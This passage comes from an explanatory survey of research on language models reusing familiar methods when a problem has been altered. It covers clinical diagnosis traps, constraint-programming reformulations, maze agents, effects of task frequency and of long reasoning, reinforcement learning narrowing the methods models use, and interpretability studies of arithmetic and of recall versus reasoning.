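| Lingshu-32B | 27.7% | 54.2% | 22% |

All these models kept the old diagnosis much more often than they switched to the right one. This imbalance is more concerning than a trap rate near 50% alone, because choosing between the two diseases by coin toss would produce the same trap rate but would also give the right diagnosis half the time.

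Some of the failures may be due to gaps in medical knowledge, such as not knowing why a past thrombosis should change the diagnosis. Chen and colleagues also chose cases where the two diseases had almost equal estimated probabilities, so even the control cases were difficult, and GPT-5 missed 46% of them.

The models' reasoning provides some evidence that they also neglected the decisive facts. In over 35% of the GPT-5 errors examined, the model never mentioned the key finding. In others it mentioned the finding but did not analyse it enough, or invented a mechanism to make it fit the wrong diagnosis. Inventing a mechanism resembles o1's explanation that the chicken in the duck riddle was really a duck. GPT-5 sorted these errors, although human experts checked a sample.

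Chen and colleagues' results don't support their "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness" argument that larger models are more vulnerable because they learn common patterns too well. They acknowledge finding no meaningful correlation between size and robustness. The two larger Qwen3 models kept the old diagnosis less often than the 14-billion-parameter one, although the larger Lingshu model kept it more often than the smaller one. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had high trap rates, but their developers have not published the models' sizes.

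They then built a system that makes Qwen3-32B list the patient's findings and check each candidate disease against the medical literature. The system also draws on reasoning from 853 training cases. The share of pairs with both cases correct rose from 12% to 24%, but most of the gain came from better diagnosis overall. Among pairs where the control diagnosis was right, the share of correct switches rose only from 29% to 35%.

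The study builds on *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025). According to Chen and colleagues, that earlier paper found that models exhibit the Einstellung effect in clinical problems by relying on statistical shortcuts instead of logical reasoning. The paired cases add a check on whether a model changes its answer when the decisive finding changes.

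### Standard programs for reworded problems

Programmers can also reuse a familiar method when they translate a problem into code. In constraint programming, a person describes a problem as a set of unknowns and the rules they must satisfy, and a program called a solver searches for values that fit. In *When Words Change the Model*, Pellegrino and Mauro (2025) asked three language models to write such descriptions for Sudoku and ten problems from CSPLib, a public library of well-known examples. They also wrote two variants of each problem, one with a new story and one with both a new story and a distracting sentence.

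The number of descriptions that they considered correct, out of 11, was:

| Version | Claude 4 | GPT-4 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| New story | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| New story and distraction | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Pellegrino and Mauro meant both edits to preserve the problem's structure, so recognising the original and reusing its standard description should be a valid recast. Most of the failures are therefore missed opportunities to reuse a known solution, the opposite of the round-table error.

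The models did make some of these recasts. In a story about delivery drones, all three identified a Latin square, a grid in which each symbol appears once in every row and column. DeepSeek R1 identified placing signal beacons along a path as equivalent to the Golomb ruler problem, where the distances between marks on a ruler must all be different.

Other errors came from recasting a problem as the wrong type. All three models correctly handled the new Sudoku story, which is about placing queens in different garments on a chessboard. But when the wording included an instruction to "maximise" the number of garments on the board, they all treated the puzzle as an optimisation problem, where the solver looks for the best of many solutions. In the original, any solution that satisfies the rules is equally good.

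Some of these errors are debatable. In one story, a coordinator wants research teams to be "as interdisciplinary as possible". The models added a rule for this, and the researchers counted it as a mistake because it was not part of the stated objective. A real coordinator would probably want the rule, so the low scores in the last row partly reflect disagreement about what the user asked for.

The best sign of a memorised method comes from a problem about scheduling cars on an assembly line. The description gives each workstation's capacity as a percentage, but Claude 4 and DeepSeek R1 didn't use percentages in their code. Both did when the story was about knapsacks instead of cars. Pellegrino and Mauro suspect the models reproduced a common version of the car problem, which usually doesn't use percentages.

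Reuse helped here because the models' descriptions of the car problem were correct. With knapsacks, all three models made a new mistake, treating the number required of each type as a single total. The study covered so few problems, with one attempt at each, that it is better as a source of examples than as a measure of how often models reuse code.

### Using a switch like a key

In the examples so far, the prompt contained the information that should have changed the model's approach. In a maze with unexplained controls, the model has to learn from experience that a familiar action doesn't work. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested this with 50 mazes, shown to the models as top-down images.

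The models had six actions, including "pickup" and "toggle", but no explanation of the objects. A model must stand on a key and use "pickup" to collect it. It can then open the matching door by using "toggle" from an adjacent square. Some mazes also have a gate that only a switch can open. The switch looks like a circle on the floor, and the model must stand on it and use "toggle".

GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of the 15 mazes without a switch, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 7. Neither solved any of the 35 mazes with a switch. Both used familiar actions on the unfamiliar objects. Astra tried to pick up a switch 63 times and used toggle on the gate as if it were a door, but it never used toggle while standing on a switch. Opus tried to pick up switches 108 times, and 199 of its 200 ineffective toggles were at a gate from an adjacent square.

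Treating an unknown object like a key is a reasonable first guess, especially since a failed attempt only uses up a step. The models' mistake was repeating the guess after it had failed. In Gentner's terms, they retrieved a plausible analogy but did not evaluate it properly.

This explanation is plausible but not certain. The researchers tested only one unfamiliar mechanism, so the models may have struggled with this particular picture of a switch. They also chose the hardest of the 12 setups they had tried. In a pilot with three models, removing the text description of the maze cut the number of solved mazes from 27 to 5 out of 45. Explaining the mechanisms in the prompt didn't help in that pilot, which suggests ignorance of the rules was not the only difficulty. The study also had no human comparison.

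Opus's trouble picking up keys is a clearer case of using a known method in the wrong setting. The researchers built the maze on MiniGrid, a public software package in which an agent picks up a key from the next square. In their version, the agent must stand on the key to pick it up. Opus tried to pick up keys from the next square 570 times, but only 7 times while standing on one. All eight of its failures in mazes without a switch ended with it repeatedly trying to pick up a key from the next square.

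The setup may have prolonged the loop. At each step, the model saw only the current picture and the three before it, with the action it had taken each time, plus a summary of keys collected and doors opened. Of the 2,599 prompts Opus received, 472 were identical to the previous one. The model could see from the recent pictures that picking up the key had just failed, but with a longer record of its failures it might have tried something else sooner.

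## What makes a model fall back on the familiar

The same model may handle one altered problem and fail on another. Researchers have suggested that the outcome may depend on how common the familiar version is in the training text, how long the model reasons, how far it is from the answer, or whether reinforcement learning has reduced the number of methods it tries.

### How common the familiar version is

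McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which have a fixed answer, so neither the task's frequency nor the answer's probability ought to matter.

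In one task, GPT-4 had to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence had a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 was also more accurate when the hidden sentence was a likely one, decoding 51% of those messages and 13% of the unlikely ones.

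Models may make these errors without recasting the problem as a familiar one. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. If it had used the temperature formula, it would have answered 622.4. A simpler explanation is that it had been trained much less on the rare formula.

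Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, added a check on whether the model had understood what was unusual. They changed one rule in each of 11 familiar tasks. In base 9, for example, the digits stop at 8 and "10" means nine, so 25 + 36 is 62 instead of 61. A separate, much easier question tested whether the model knew the new rule, for instance by asking which number comes next. GPT-4 gave these results when asked to reason step by step:

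| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Easy question about the changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base 10 or base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Running a Python program, with list positions counted from 0 or from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging if a chess opening is legal, with knights and bishops in their usual or swapped places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |

GPT-4 usually knew the new rule but often failed to apply it. In chess, it did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

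The other number bases suggest that frequency was part of the reason. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to base 10, but programmers use bases 8 and 16 much more. GPT-4 scored 60% in base 8 and 74% in base 16, compared with 39% in base 9 and 57% in base 11. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an unusual base may be harder in itself, since base 11, for example, needs an extra digit. But base 16 needs six, so extra digits can't explain why GPT-4 did better in base 16. Sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised the base 9 score to 88%, which shows that GPT-4 could mostly do the task after seeing examples.

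Training for reasoning reduced the effect of task frequency. In a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's o1-preview did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks. The difference came back when they made two of the tasks harder. For example, o1-preview was better at sorting a list into alphabetical order than into reverse order if every word began with "i". It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, although it got almost all of both kinds right. The likelihood of the answer still had a large effect. Cipher scores ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

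Smaller models trained with reinforcement learning can still lose a lot of accuracy when a rule is unfamiliar. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 74.8% to 41.2% on problems whose rules contradicted known facts, and a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. According to the paper, the models fell back on what they had memorised instead of applying the new rule. This is closer to recasting the problem as a familiar one than GPT-4's arithmetic error was.

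None of these experiments changed how often a task appeared in the training text, so they don't prove that frequency caused the errors. But the riddle study described earlier also suggests that frequency matters, since models that had memorised a riddle more closely did worse on its altered version. Frequency seems to me the best supported of the proposed triggers.

### Long reasoning

A long chain of thought gives a model more room both to check an unusual condition and to reinterpret it. Jang and colleagues, whose test included the infertile rabbits, compared models with and without long reasoning on 164 altered problems. They based 34 on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 50 on the hardest level of MATH500, a selection from the MATH collection. The other 80 were trivial versions of puzzles built on ten ideas. In one, 12 coins are identical, but a rumour says one is heavier,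 and the solver has to say which. In another, the solver must measure out exactly three gallons and has a three-gallon jug.

There were seven pairs of models. In four pairs, the same model answered with its "thinking" mode off and on, which makes for the cleanest comparison. The share of correct answers changed as follows:

| Model | Altered puzzles, off → on | Altered AIME, off → on | Altered MATH500, off → on |
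|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% → 37.2% | 43.4% → 29.6% | 47.1% → 30.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% → 38.0% | 42.7% → 20.8% | 53.5% → 23.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% → 52.8% | 50.7% → 46.7% | 36.0% → 32.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% → 65.6% | 52.2% → 46.1% | 49.8% → 48.0% |

Thinking greatly harmed both Qwen3 models but made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash on the puzzles. The remaining pairs were separate models, which may differ in ways other than thinking. DeepSeek R1 scored 3 to 9 points below DeepSeek V3, its counterpart without long reasoning. QwQ-32B scored lower than Qwen2.5-32B on the mathematics but 8 points higher on the puzzles.

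Long reasoning does not always make a model fall back on the familiar, and more of it can even help. When Jang and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high, its score rose from 19% to 23% on the altered AIME problems and from 27% to 39% on the altered MATH500 problems. The effect probably depends on how the developer trained the model to reason.

Jang and colleagues found three patterns in the faulty reasoning:

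- In "interpretation overload", the model considers several readings of a plain statement and may switch between them partway through. The "temporarily infertile" rabbits seem to belong here.
- In "input distrust", it assumes that the text contains a typo, a translation error or some other mistake. One model read "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi, a famous puzzle about moving discs between pegs.
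- In "partial instruction attention", it follows only some of the instructions, usually the later or more prominent ones.

The mathematics scores need some caution because the answer key contains mistakes. A language model wrote the alterations, and another language model and a human annotator checked them. Of the six altered mathematics problems printed as samples, three still have a faulty answer:

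- One asks for the solutions of (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero.
- Another asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi), where the letters stand for the numbers 1 to 9 and a to f are consecutive. The worked solution gives 1/36, but (2×3×5 − 1×4×6)/(7×8×9) is 1/84.
- A third asks for the least value of a + b when b can be any number above 1, so there is no least value.

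Mistakes like these could penalise a model for reasoning carefully, for example by giving it no credit when it rejects −1. These mistakes can't explain the drops on the puzzles, which were more than 20 points for three of the four models in the table. However, the 80 puzzles are based on only ten ideas, so a model that misreads one idea may lose several points.

### Two measures of the original's influence

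To measure how much of a solution resembles the solution to the original problem, Jang and colleagues defined a contamination ratio. They split the model's reasoning into n paragraphs and used another model to turn each paragraph into a list of numbers, rᵢ, that represents its meaning. They did the same for a solution to the original problem, o, and a solution to the altered one, m. The ratio is

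C = (1/n) × Σ 1[cos(rᵢ, o) > cos(rᵢ, m)],

where cos measures how similar two lists are and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If 12 of 20 paragraphs are more similar to the original solution, the ratio is 60%.

Accuracy hardly changed as the ratio rose to about 40%, but fell sharply above that. In solutions with wrong answers, the ratio tended to rise as the reasoning went on. This fits the idea that the model starts with the problem it was given and drifts towards the familiar one.

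The ratio is a rough measure, though. It compares each paragraph with only one solution to each problem, but there may be other good ones. It also assigns every paragraph to one side, even one unrelated to either solution. And a model that discusses the original problem to explain why it doesn't apply may get a high ratio for good reasoning. In the chameleon puzzle, o1 worked through the number theory from the original problem and still gave the right answer.

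The second measure, p-pass@1, is meant to separate failing to understand a condition from understanding it and then ignoring it. It is the accuracy among attempts that showed an understanding of the problem:

p-pass@1 = Σ cₖpₖ / Σ pₖ,

where cₖ is 1 if attempt k has the right answer, and pₖ is 1 if the attempt showed that the model understood the conditions. If eight of ten attempts showed understanding and four of those eight were correct, the score is 50%, whatever happened in the other two. For Qwen3-32B on the puzzles, it fell from 74% with thinking off to 38% with thinking on.

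GPT-4o-mini decided whether an attempt showed understanding by checking whether any part of its first 15 paragraphs resembled a step in the correct solution. Those paragraphs may contain all of a short answer but little of a long chain of thought. For models that answer briefly, the judge may therefore have been recognising correct solutions rather than understanding, which would inflate their p-pass@1. The choice of measure affects some results. On the puzzles, QwQ-32B beat Qwen2.5-32B by 8 points in plain accuracy but was 2 points behind on p-pass@1. The Qwen3 models show large drops on both measures.

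### Cutting the reasoning short

If long reasoning makes a model fall back on the familiar, stopping it early should help. Jang and colleagues let Qwen3-32B reason for a set number of tokens, then inserted a sentence that made it answer at once. They also tried three hints telling the model that the problem contained no typos and that it should follow the instructions as written.

| Qwen3-32B | Altered AIME | Original AIME | Altered MATH500 | Original MATH500 |
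|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 29.6% | 72.8% | 30.6% | 85.5% |
| 2,000 tokens | 51.5% | 28.7% | 42.0% | 68.0% |
| Largest budget (10,000 tokens for AIME, 6,000 for MATH500) | 36.0% | 57.4% | 34.0% | 81.0% |
| Best hint for the altered problems | 42.7% | 75.7% | 40.5% | 85.5% |

When limited to 2,000 tokens, the model did much better on the altered AIME problems but much worse on the originals, which need long calculations. On these figures, the limit would improve overall accuracy only if more than about two-thirds of the AIME problems were altered (or about 61% of the MATH500 problems), and few users would encounter such a mix.

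The hints offered a better trade-off between altered and original problems. The best one raised the score on the altered AIME problems by 13 points without lowering it on the originals. The other two raised the altered AIME score by 6 to 8 points, and the weakest hint added only 1 point on MATH500. Even with the best hint, Qwen3-32B got more than half of the altered problems wrong, so suspected misprints can account for only part of its failures.

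It is also unclear why more thinking would bring a familiar solution back. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) attributes excessive reasoning to an internal bias, an answer the model favours before it reasons. When the researchers made DeepSeek R1 answer a competition problem immediately, it kept giving numbers between 15 and 25, although the correct answer was 211. Such a strong first guess might influence the reasoning that follows. However, R1's guess was not the known answer to another problem, so the example provides little evidence about recasts.

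### Difficulty and distance from the answer

A model might also rely on surface features when it can't yet work out how to reach the answer. *First Heuristic Then Rational* (Aoki, Kudo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with problems like the following. Peggy has 5 apples, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy, and Judy has 2 more than Walter. How many does Judy have? The shortest solution goes from Peggy (5) to Walter (7) to Judy (9). Judy's mother is irrelevant, but a model may still consider her because the phrase "Judy's mother" contains the name "Judy".

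Such names did mislead the models of the time. Aoki and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to grade-school problems. Google's PaLM 2 used that sentence in 58% of cases when it contained a matching name and in 18% when it did not. For GPT-4, the figures were 36% and 21%.

The main experiment used problems with five steps. The researchers gave a model the correct solution up to some point and recorded whether its next step used the relevant fact or a misleading one. They calculated

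r = misleading choices / (misleading choices + correct choices),

so picking between the two at random would give 0.5. The ratio was higher when more steps remained, and at the early steps it was typically above 0.5. PaLM 2 and GPT-4 showed the clearest trend. Aoki and colleagues concluded that the models could plan only a limited number of steps ahead and relied on surface features when the answer was further away than that.

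The four models are old, and being misled by a name is distraction rather than recasting. How far a model is from the answer also can't explain why it fails on trivial puzzles. The altered river crossing takes only one trip, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went wrong after it had already done the only sum it needed.

The effects of how common a task is may be easier to see when the task is hard. o1-preview showed little difference between common and rare tasks until the tasks became harder. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern in Wu and colleagues' arithmetic tests. When the numbers went from two digits to four, its score fell from 98% to 83% in base 10, but from 74% to 9% in base 16. Zhuang and colleagues' models also used arithmetic shortcuts more often as the numbers got longer. These results suggest that a model relies more on what it has practised when a problem is hard, though practice also causes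 errors on easy problems.

Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared about 170,000 pieces of reasoning from 18 models with 54 recordings of people thinking aloud. They labelled each for 28 elements of reasoning, such as working backwards from the goal or checking one's progress. On less well-defined problems, such as open-ended dilemmas, the models used a narrower set of elements and mostly reasoned forward one step at a time, although successful solutions to these problems tended to use a wider variety. The people used more abstract ideas than the models did.

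These are correlations, and the human sample is very small. People speaking aloud may also leave out steps that a model would write down. Kargupta and colleagues found stronger evidence by prompting models to follow the pattern of successful solutions. Performance on badly defined problems improved by up to 66.7%, so at least some of the models could reason in these ways but didn't do so unprompted. A model that rarely considers what kind of problem it has seems more likely to mistake one problem for another, but the study measured how varied the reasoning was, not whether models made this mistake.

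### Does reinforcement learning leave a model with fewer methods?

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat methods that earn a reward. If the model already uses one method often, that method has more chances to earn a reward, so the model comes to use it even more. An equally good but less common method may become so rare that the model never tries it.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such narrowing in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts therefore has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

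Models did better after reinforcement learning when they had one attempt per problem, but the original models did better when they had many. On the Minerva benchmark, for example, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to be the reason. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model could solve, and found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of the original model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. They concluded that the training made existing solutions easier to find and did not add new ones.

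Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) disputed the second part of this conclusion in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training and found that it learned to solve some problems it had previously failed in all 256 attempts. It also lost the ability to solve more problems than it gained, so the total number solved fell and hid the gains.

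Chen and colleagues blame the losses on training for too long. Between the 5th and the 20th pass through the training problems, the score for a single attempt on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained the model only on problems where all eight of its attempts had failed, its pass@256 on hard benchmarks was higher than before training. The losses resemble the result of the water-jar experiment, where too much practice kept some people from solving the extinction problem, although the causes may be quite different. The researchers used only one training set and don't know whether larger models behave the same way.

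Pass@k counts solved problems, so it can't show how many methods a model uses. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, measured this more directly with Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program can list all the solutions, so Zhou and Li could calculate what share of them a model found in 320 attempts.

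In one training run with a 3-billion-parameter model, the range of solutions the model found widened at first and then narrowed. Before training, it found only 10% of the solutions, largely because it rarely wrote an answer in the required format. That share rose to 34% at step 50 and fell to 11% at step 275, while accuracy on a single attempt rose from 5% to 29% between those two steps. The share also fell from 56% to 29% on the 58 problems the model could solve at both steps, so the decline did not come only from losing the harder problems.

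The model could still complete many solutions that it had stopped starting on its own. When Zhou and Li supplied an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *", the trained model produced a correct solution with that opening 21% of the time, compared with 2% when they supplied none. They also tested 28 openings that the model had used at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. Given one of these, it reached a correct solution 53% of the time, slightly more often than at step 50. Asking the model for a different method hardly helped.

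The same thing can happen with ordinary word problems. In one, Henry wants to bake twice as many cookies as last year, bakes 15 more than planned, drops 5 and has 110 left. To find how many he baked last year, one can work backwards by adding 5 to get 115, subtracting 15 to get 100 and halving that to get 50. Before reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct solutions. Afterwards, it did so in none of 64 attempts, and in 53 of them it set up an equation for last year's number instead.

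This narrowing is not inevitable. OLMo-3 was trained on worked solutions and on preferences between answers before its reinforcement learning. It still worked backwards in 6 of 64 attempts and got all 64 right. Zhou and Li also trained a model on several worked solutions to each Countdown problem, without reinforcement learning. It found 71% of all solutions, while a similar model trained with reinforcement learning found 27%. The model trained with reinforcement learning was right more often on single attempts, at 43% compared with 33%.

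Using fewer methods does no harm on the cookie problem, where the equation works just as well, but it could on an altered problem if the only remaining method no longer applies. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes that reinforcement learning helps when a model's most common answer is correct, and hurts when the model gives the correct answer, but less often than a wrong one. An altered version of a famous problem may well belong to the second group, because the famous answer is often the more common one.

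The direct evidence for this is mixed. Jang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with five models of the same size that had been trained with various kinds of reinforcement learning. All five scored lower on the altered AIME problems, but two scored higher on the altered MATH500 problems. Jang and colleagues say they did not determine which part of the training was responsible, and they did not measure how many methods each model used. Zhou and Li measured the number of methods but did not test altered problems. The models in these comparisons had at most 14 billion parameters, and the effect may be weaker in the best models. The reasoning model that disproved the unit distance conjecture pursued a construction that specialists had considered too hard to control.

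## What happens inside the model

When a model gives the famous answer to an altered puzzle, the output alone doesn't show where the error occurred. The model may never have registered the altered condition, or it may have computed the right answer internally and still produced the famous one. Researchers try to distinguish these cases by studying the numbers a model computes between receiving a prompt and answering it.

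### Probing, patching and ablation

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another, and neurons (small units that respond to particular patterns) process the information at each position. Researchers study these components in three main ways:

- In probing, they train a simple classifier to predict something, such as the answer to a sum, from the activations at one layer. If it works on new prompts, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it.
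- In patching, they run the model on two prompts and copy some activations from one run into the other. If the answer changes, those activations affect it.
- In ablation, they switch a component off, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and see what the model can no longer do.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used all three methods in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* to find out how four open models do simple arithmetic. For example, they gave Llama 3 8B the prompt "226 − 68 =" and copied in activations from an unrelated sum, such as 21 + 17, to see which components mattered. A few attention heads carried the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position. Probes could read the answer at that position only from layer 16 onwards, which suggested that neurons in the later layers produced it.

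### How partial rules produce a correct sum

Many of these neurons act as simple rules. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of a single number, such as the first one being even, and pass it on to later layers. None of them can solve 226 − 68 alone, but many small increases together make 158 the highest-scoring answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic, and 91% of those neurons matched a rule type the researchers had listed.

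Ablation showed that the rules affect the model's answers. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on sums that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other sums fell less. The model still solved many of the affected sums because other rules also made the right answer more likely.

On average, more neurons applied to the sums the model got wrong than to the sums it got right, so a shortage of rules does not explain its mistakes. On the sums it got wrong, however, those neurons together promoted the correct answer slightly less strongly. A model can therefore classify a problem correctly and still get the answer wrong.

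Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They looked for features, patterns of activation that correspond to something recognisable, such as "ends in 9". For 36 + 59, the calculation runs along two paths at once:

1. On the approximate path, features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a feature for "the sum is about 92".
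2. On the exact path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for "the sum ends in 5".
3. The results combine. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Neither path can add two numbers alone, but together they can. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so the answer is always right if the last digit is correct and the estimate is off by less than 5. Here the estimate is off by 3. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a similar arrangement, in which part of a model computes several remainders in parallel. For 6 + 8, the remainders after dividing the sum by 2, 5 and 10 are 0, 4 and 4. Remainders for larger divisors can then distinguish 14 from 4 or 24, which share those three remainders.

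A model that uses heuristics can still have a sound method if its rules together cover every case. The rules in Llama 3 8B did not quite do this, since the model still got some sums wrong. Nikankin and colleagues also note that their models process numbers such as 226 as a single token, which makes the digit-by-digit method taught in schools hard to use. A model that processes one digit at a time might work differently.

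### Matching pieces and skipping steps

A longer calculation may also consist of familiar pieces. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) represented calculations as graphs in which each node is an intermediate result. For 7 × 49, the nodes include 7 × 9 = 63, 7 × 4 = 28, and 28 + 6 = 34, where the 6 is carried from 63. Writing the 3 from 63 after 34 gives the answer, 343. The researchers proposed that models solve such problems by matching parts of the graph to calculations they have seen, without learning the general procedure.

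After training on about 1.8 million multiplications, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones, even when its training included the written steps. How often the necessary pieces of the calculation had appeared in training partly explained its success on new problems.

Some pieces of an answer are predictable without the full calculation. To find them, Dziri and colleagues used relative information gain,

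(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about part of the answer, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty left once X is known. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so knowing those removes all the uncertainty and the gain is 1. The first digits help less. Both 12 × 13 and 19 × 19 multiply numbers that start with 1, but the answers are 156 and 361. Models learned both patterns, although only the first always holds.

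Dziri and colleagues inferred the matching from training data and answers, not from activations, and their models are now very old. Current models can do mathematics far harder than multiplication, as the disproof of the unit distance conjecture shows, so the older models' failures on larger problems are poor evidence about current ones. The hypothesis still plausibly explains how a model could recast parts of a problem without recognising the whole.

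In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied theoretically whether a model with few layers can get the same result as a process with many steps. Suppose a light is initially off and someone presses its switch many times. You can work out whether it ends up on by following each press, or more quickly by counting the presses and checking whether the total is odd. Counting is a reduction in the sense described earlier, because it provably gives the same answer. A single layer of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can do this.

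Liu and colleagues proved that such shortcuts exist for every process with a fixed, finite set of states. The shortcut combines the steps in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on, which takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 steps. For many processes, a fixed number of layers is enough for sequences of any length. For others, such as tracking five objects as someone shuffles them, no fixed number is enough unless a widely doubted conjecture in complexity theory is true.

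These shortcuts are exact for sequences of the length they were built for, unlike the unreliable rules that Geirhos and colleagues call shortcuts. But the versions that networks learned in training did well on familiar kinds of sequence and poorly on others, including sequences of new lengths. For instance, a network could learn which counts up to 40 are odd without learning how to classify 41. Training models to write out intermediate states helped by leading them towards the slower step-by-step method.

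Other shortcuts were never exact. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe models that treated operations as if their order didn't matter. This worked on problems with a fixed template but failed when researchers shuffled the statements. The shortcut depended on the statements being in a fixed order, which the models had no way of checking.

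### Is there a switch between recall and reasoning?

If a model had separate internal modes for recalling an answer and working one out, researchers might be able to see which one it used on an altered problem. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a difference in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for questions that need reasoning, such as (5 + 2) × 3, and subtracted the average for questions that need recall, such as the capital of the USA. The result is a direction r in the space of activations. Adding a multiple of it,

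h′ = h + αr,

moves the activations h towards "reasoning" if α is positive and towards "recall" if α is negative. Accuracy before and after this adjustment was:

| Model | Reasoning questions (MMLU-Pro) | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Recall questions (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.2% → 33.5% | 49.0% → 53.1% | 41.1% → 48.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2% → 44.7% | 61.9% → 63.5% | 37.5% → 50.1% |
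| Mistral 7B | 20.8% → 21.7% | 35.1% → 36.2% | 37.8% → 43.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.3% → 16.5% | 11.5% → 12.3% | 19.4% → 25.0% |

The gains show that the direction affects answers, but the researchers had already decided whether each type of question called for reasoning or recall, and they chose the sign of α to match. More reasoning was not always better. When asked how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times higher, Llama 3 8B reasoned that it would travel at a quarter of the original speed. After the researchers pushed it towards recall, it correctly answered that the speed of sound in air doesn't depend on frequency.

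One result bears more directly on recasting. Pushing the models away from reasoning hurt their performance more on GSM-Symbolic, the reworded version of GSM8K, than on GSM8K itself. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had seen some of the original questions and could answer them from memory.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested how stable such a direction is, using 400 questions and Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. A single direction separated maths problems from factual questions with 99.75% accuracy. However, a classifier given only the words in the questions reached 96%, so much of the separation may reflect vocabulary. In a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning, a single direction still separated the questions, but it had turned by about 63 degrees on average (a cosine of 0.45). A direction measured before training may therefore be unreliable afterwards.

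In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) used ablation, switching off selected components of a Qwen model. Switching off those most associated with recall lowered the model's recall score by 15 points and its reasoning score by 2. Switching off those associated with reasoning lowered its recall score by 3 points and its reasoning score by 14. The two abilities seem to be partly separate, but there were only 30 questions of each type, so 15 points is four or five questions. Two of the three layers the researchers consistently identified with reasoning were among the first in the model, which conflicts with their conclusion that early layers handle recall and later ones reasoning.

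Recasting a problem requires a model to both recall a method and work out an answer. In the plane problem, it has to recall the river method and then work out the wind speed, so a high "recall" score wouldn't show whether it had recalled the right method.

### Correct answers beneath memorised ones

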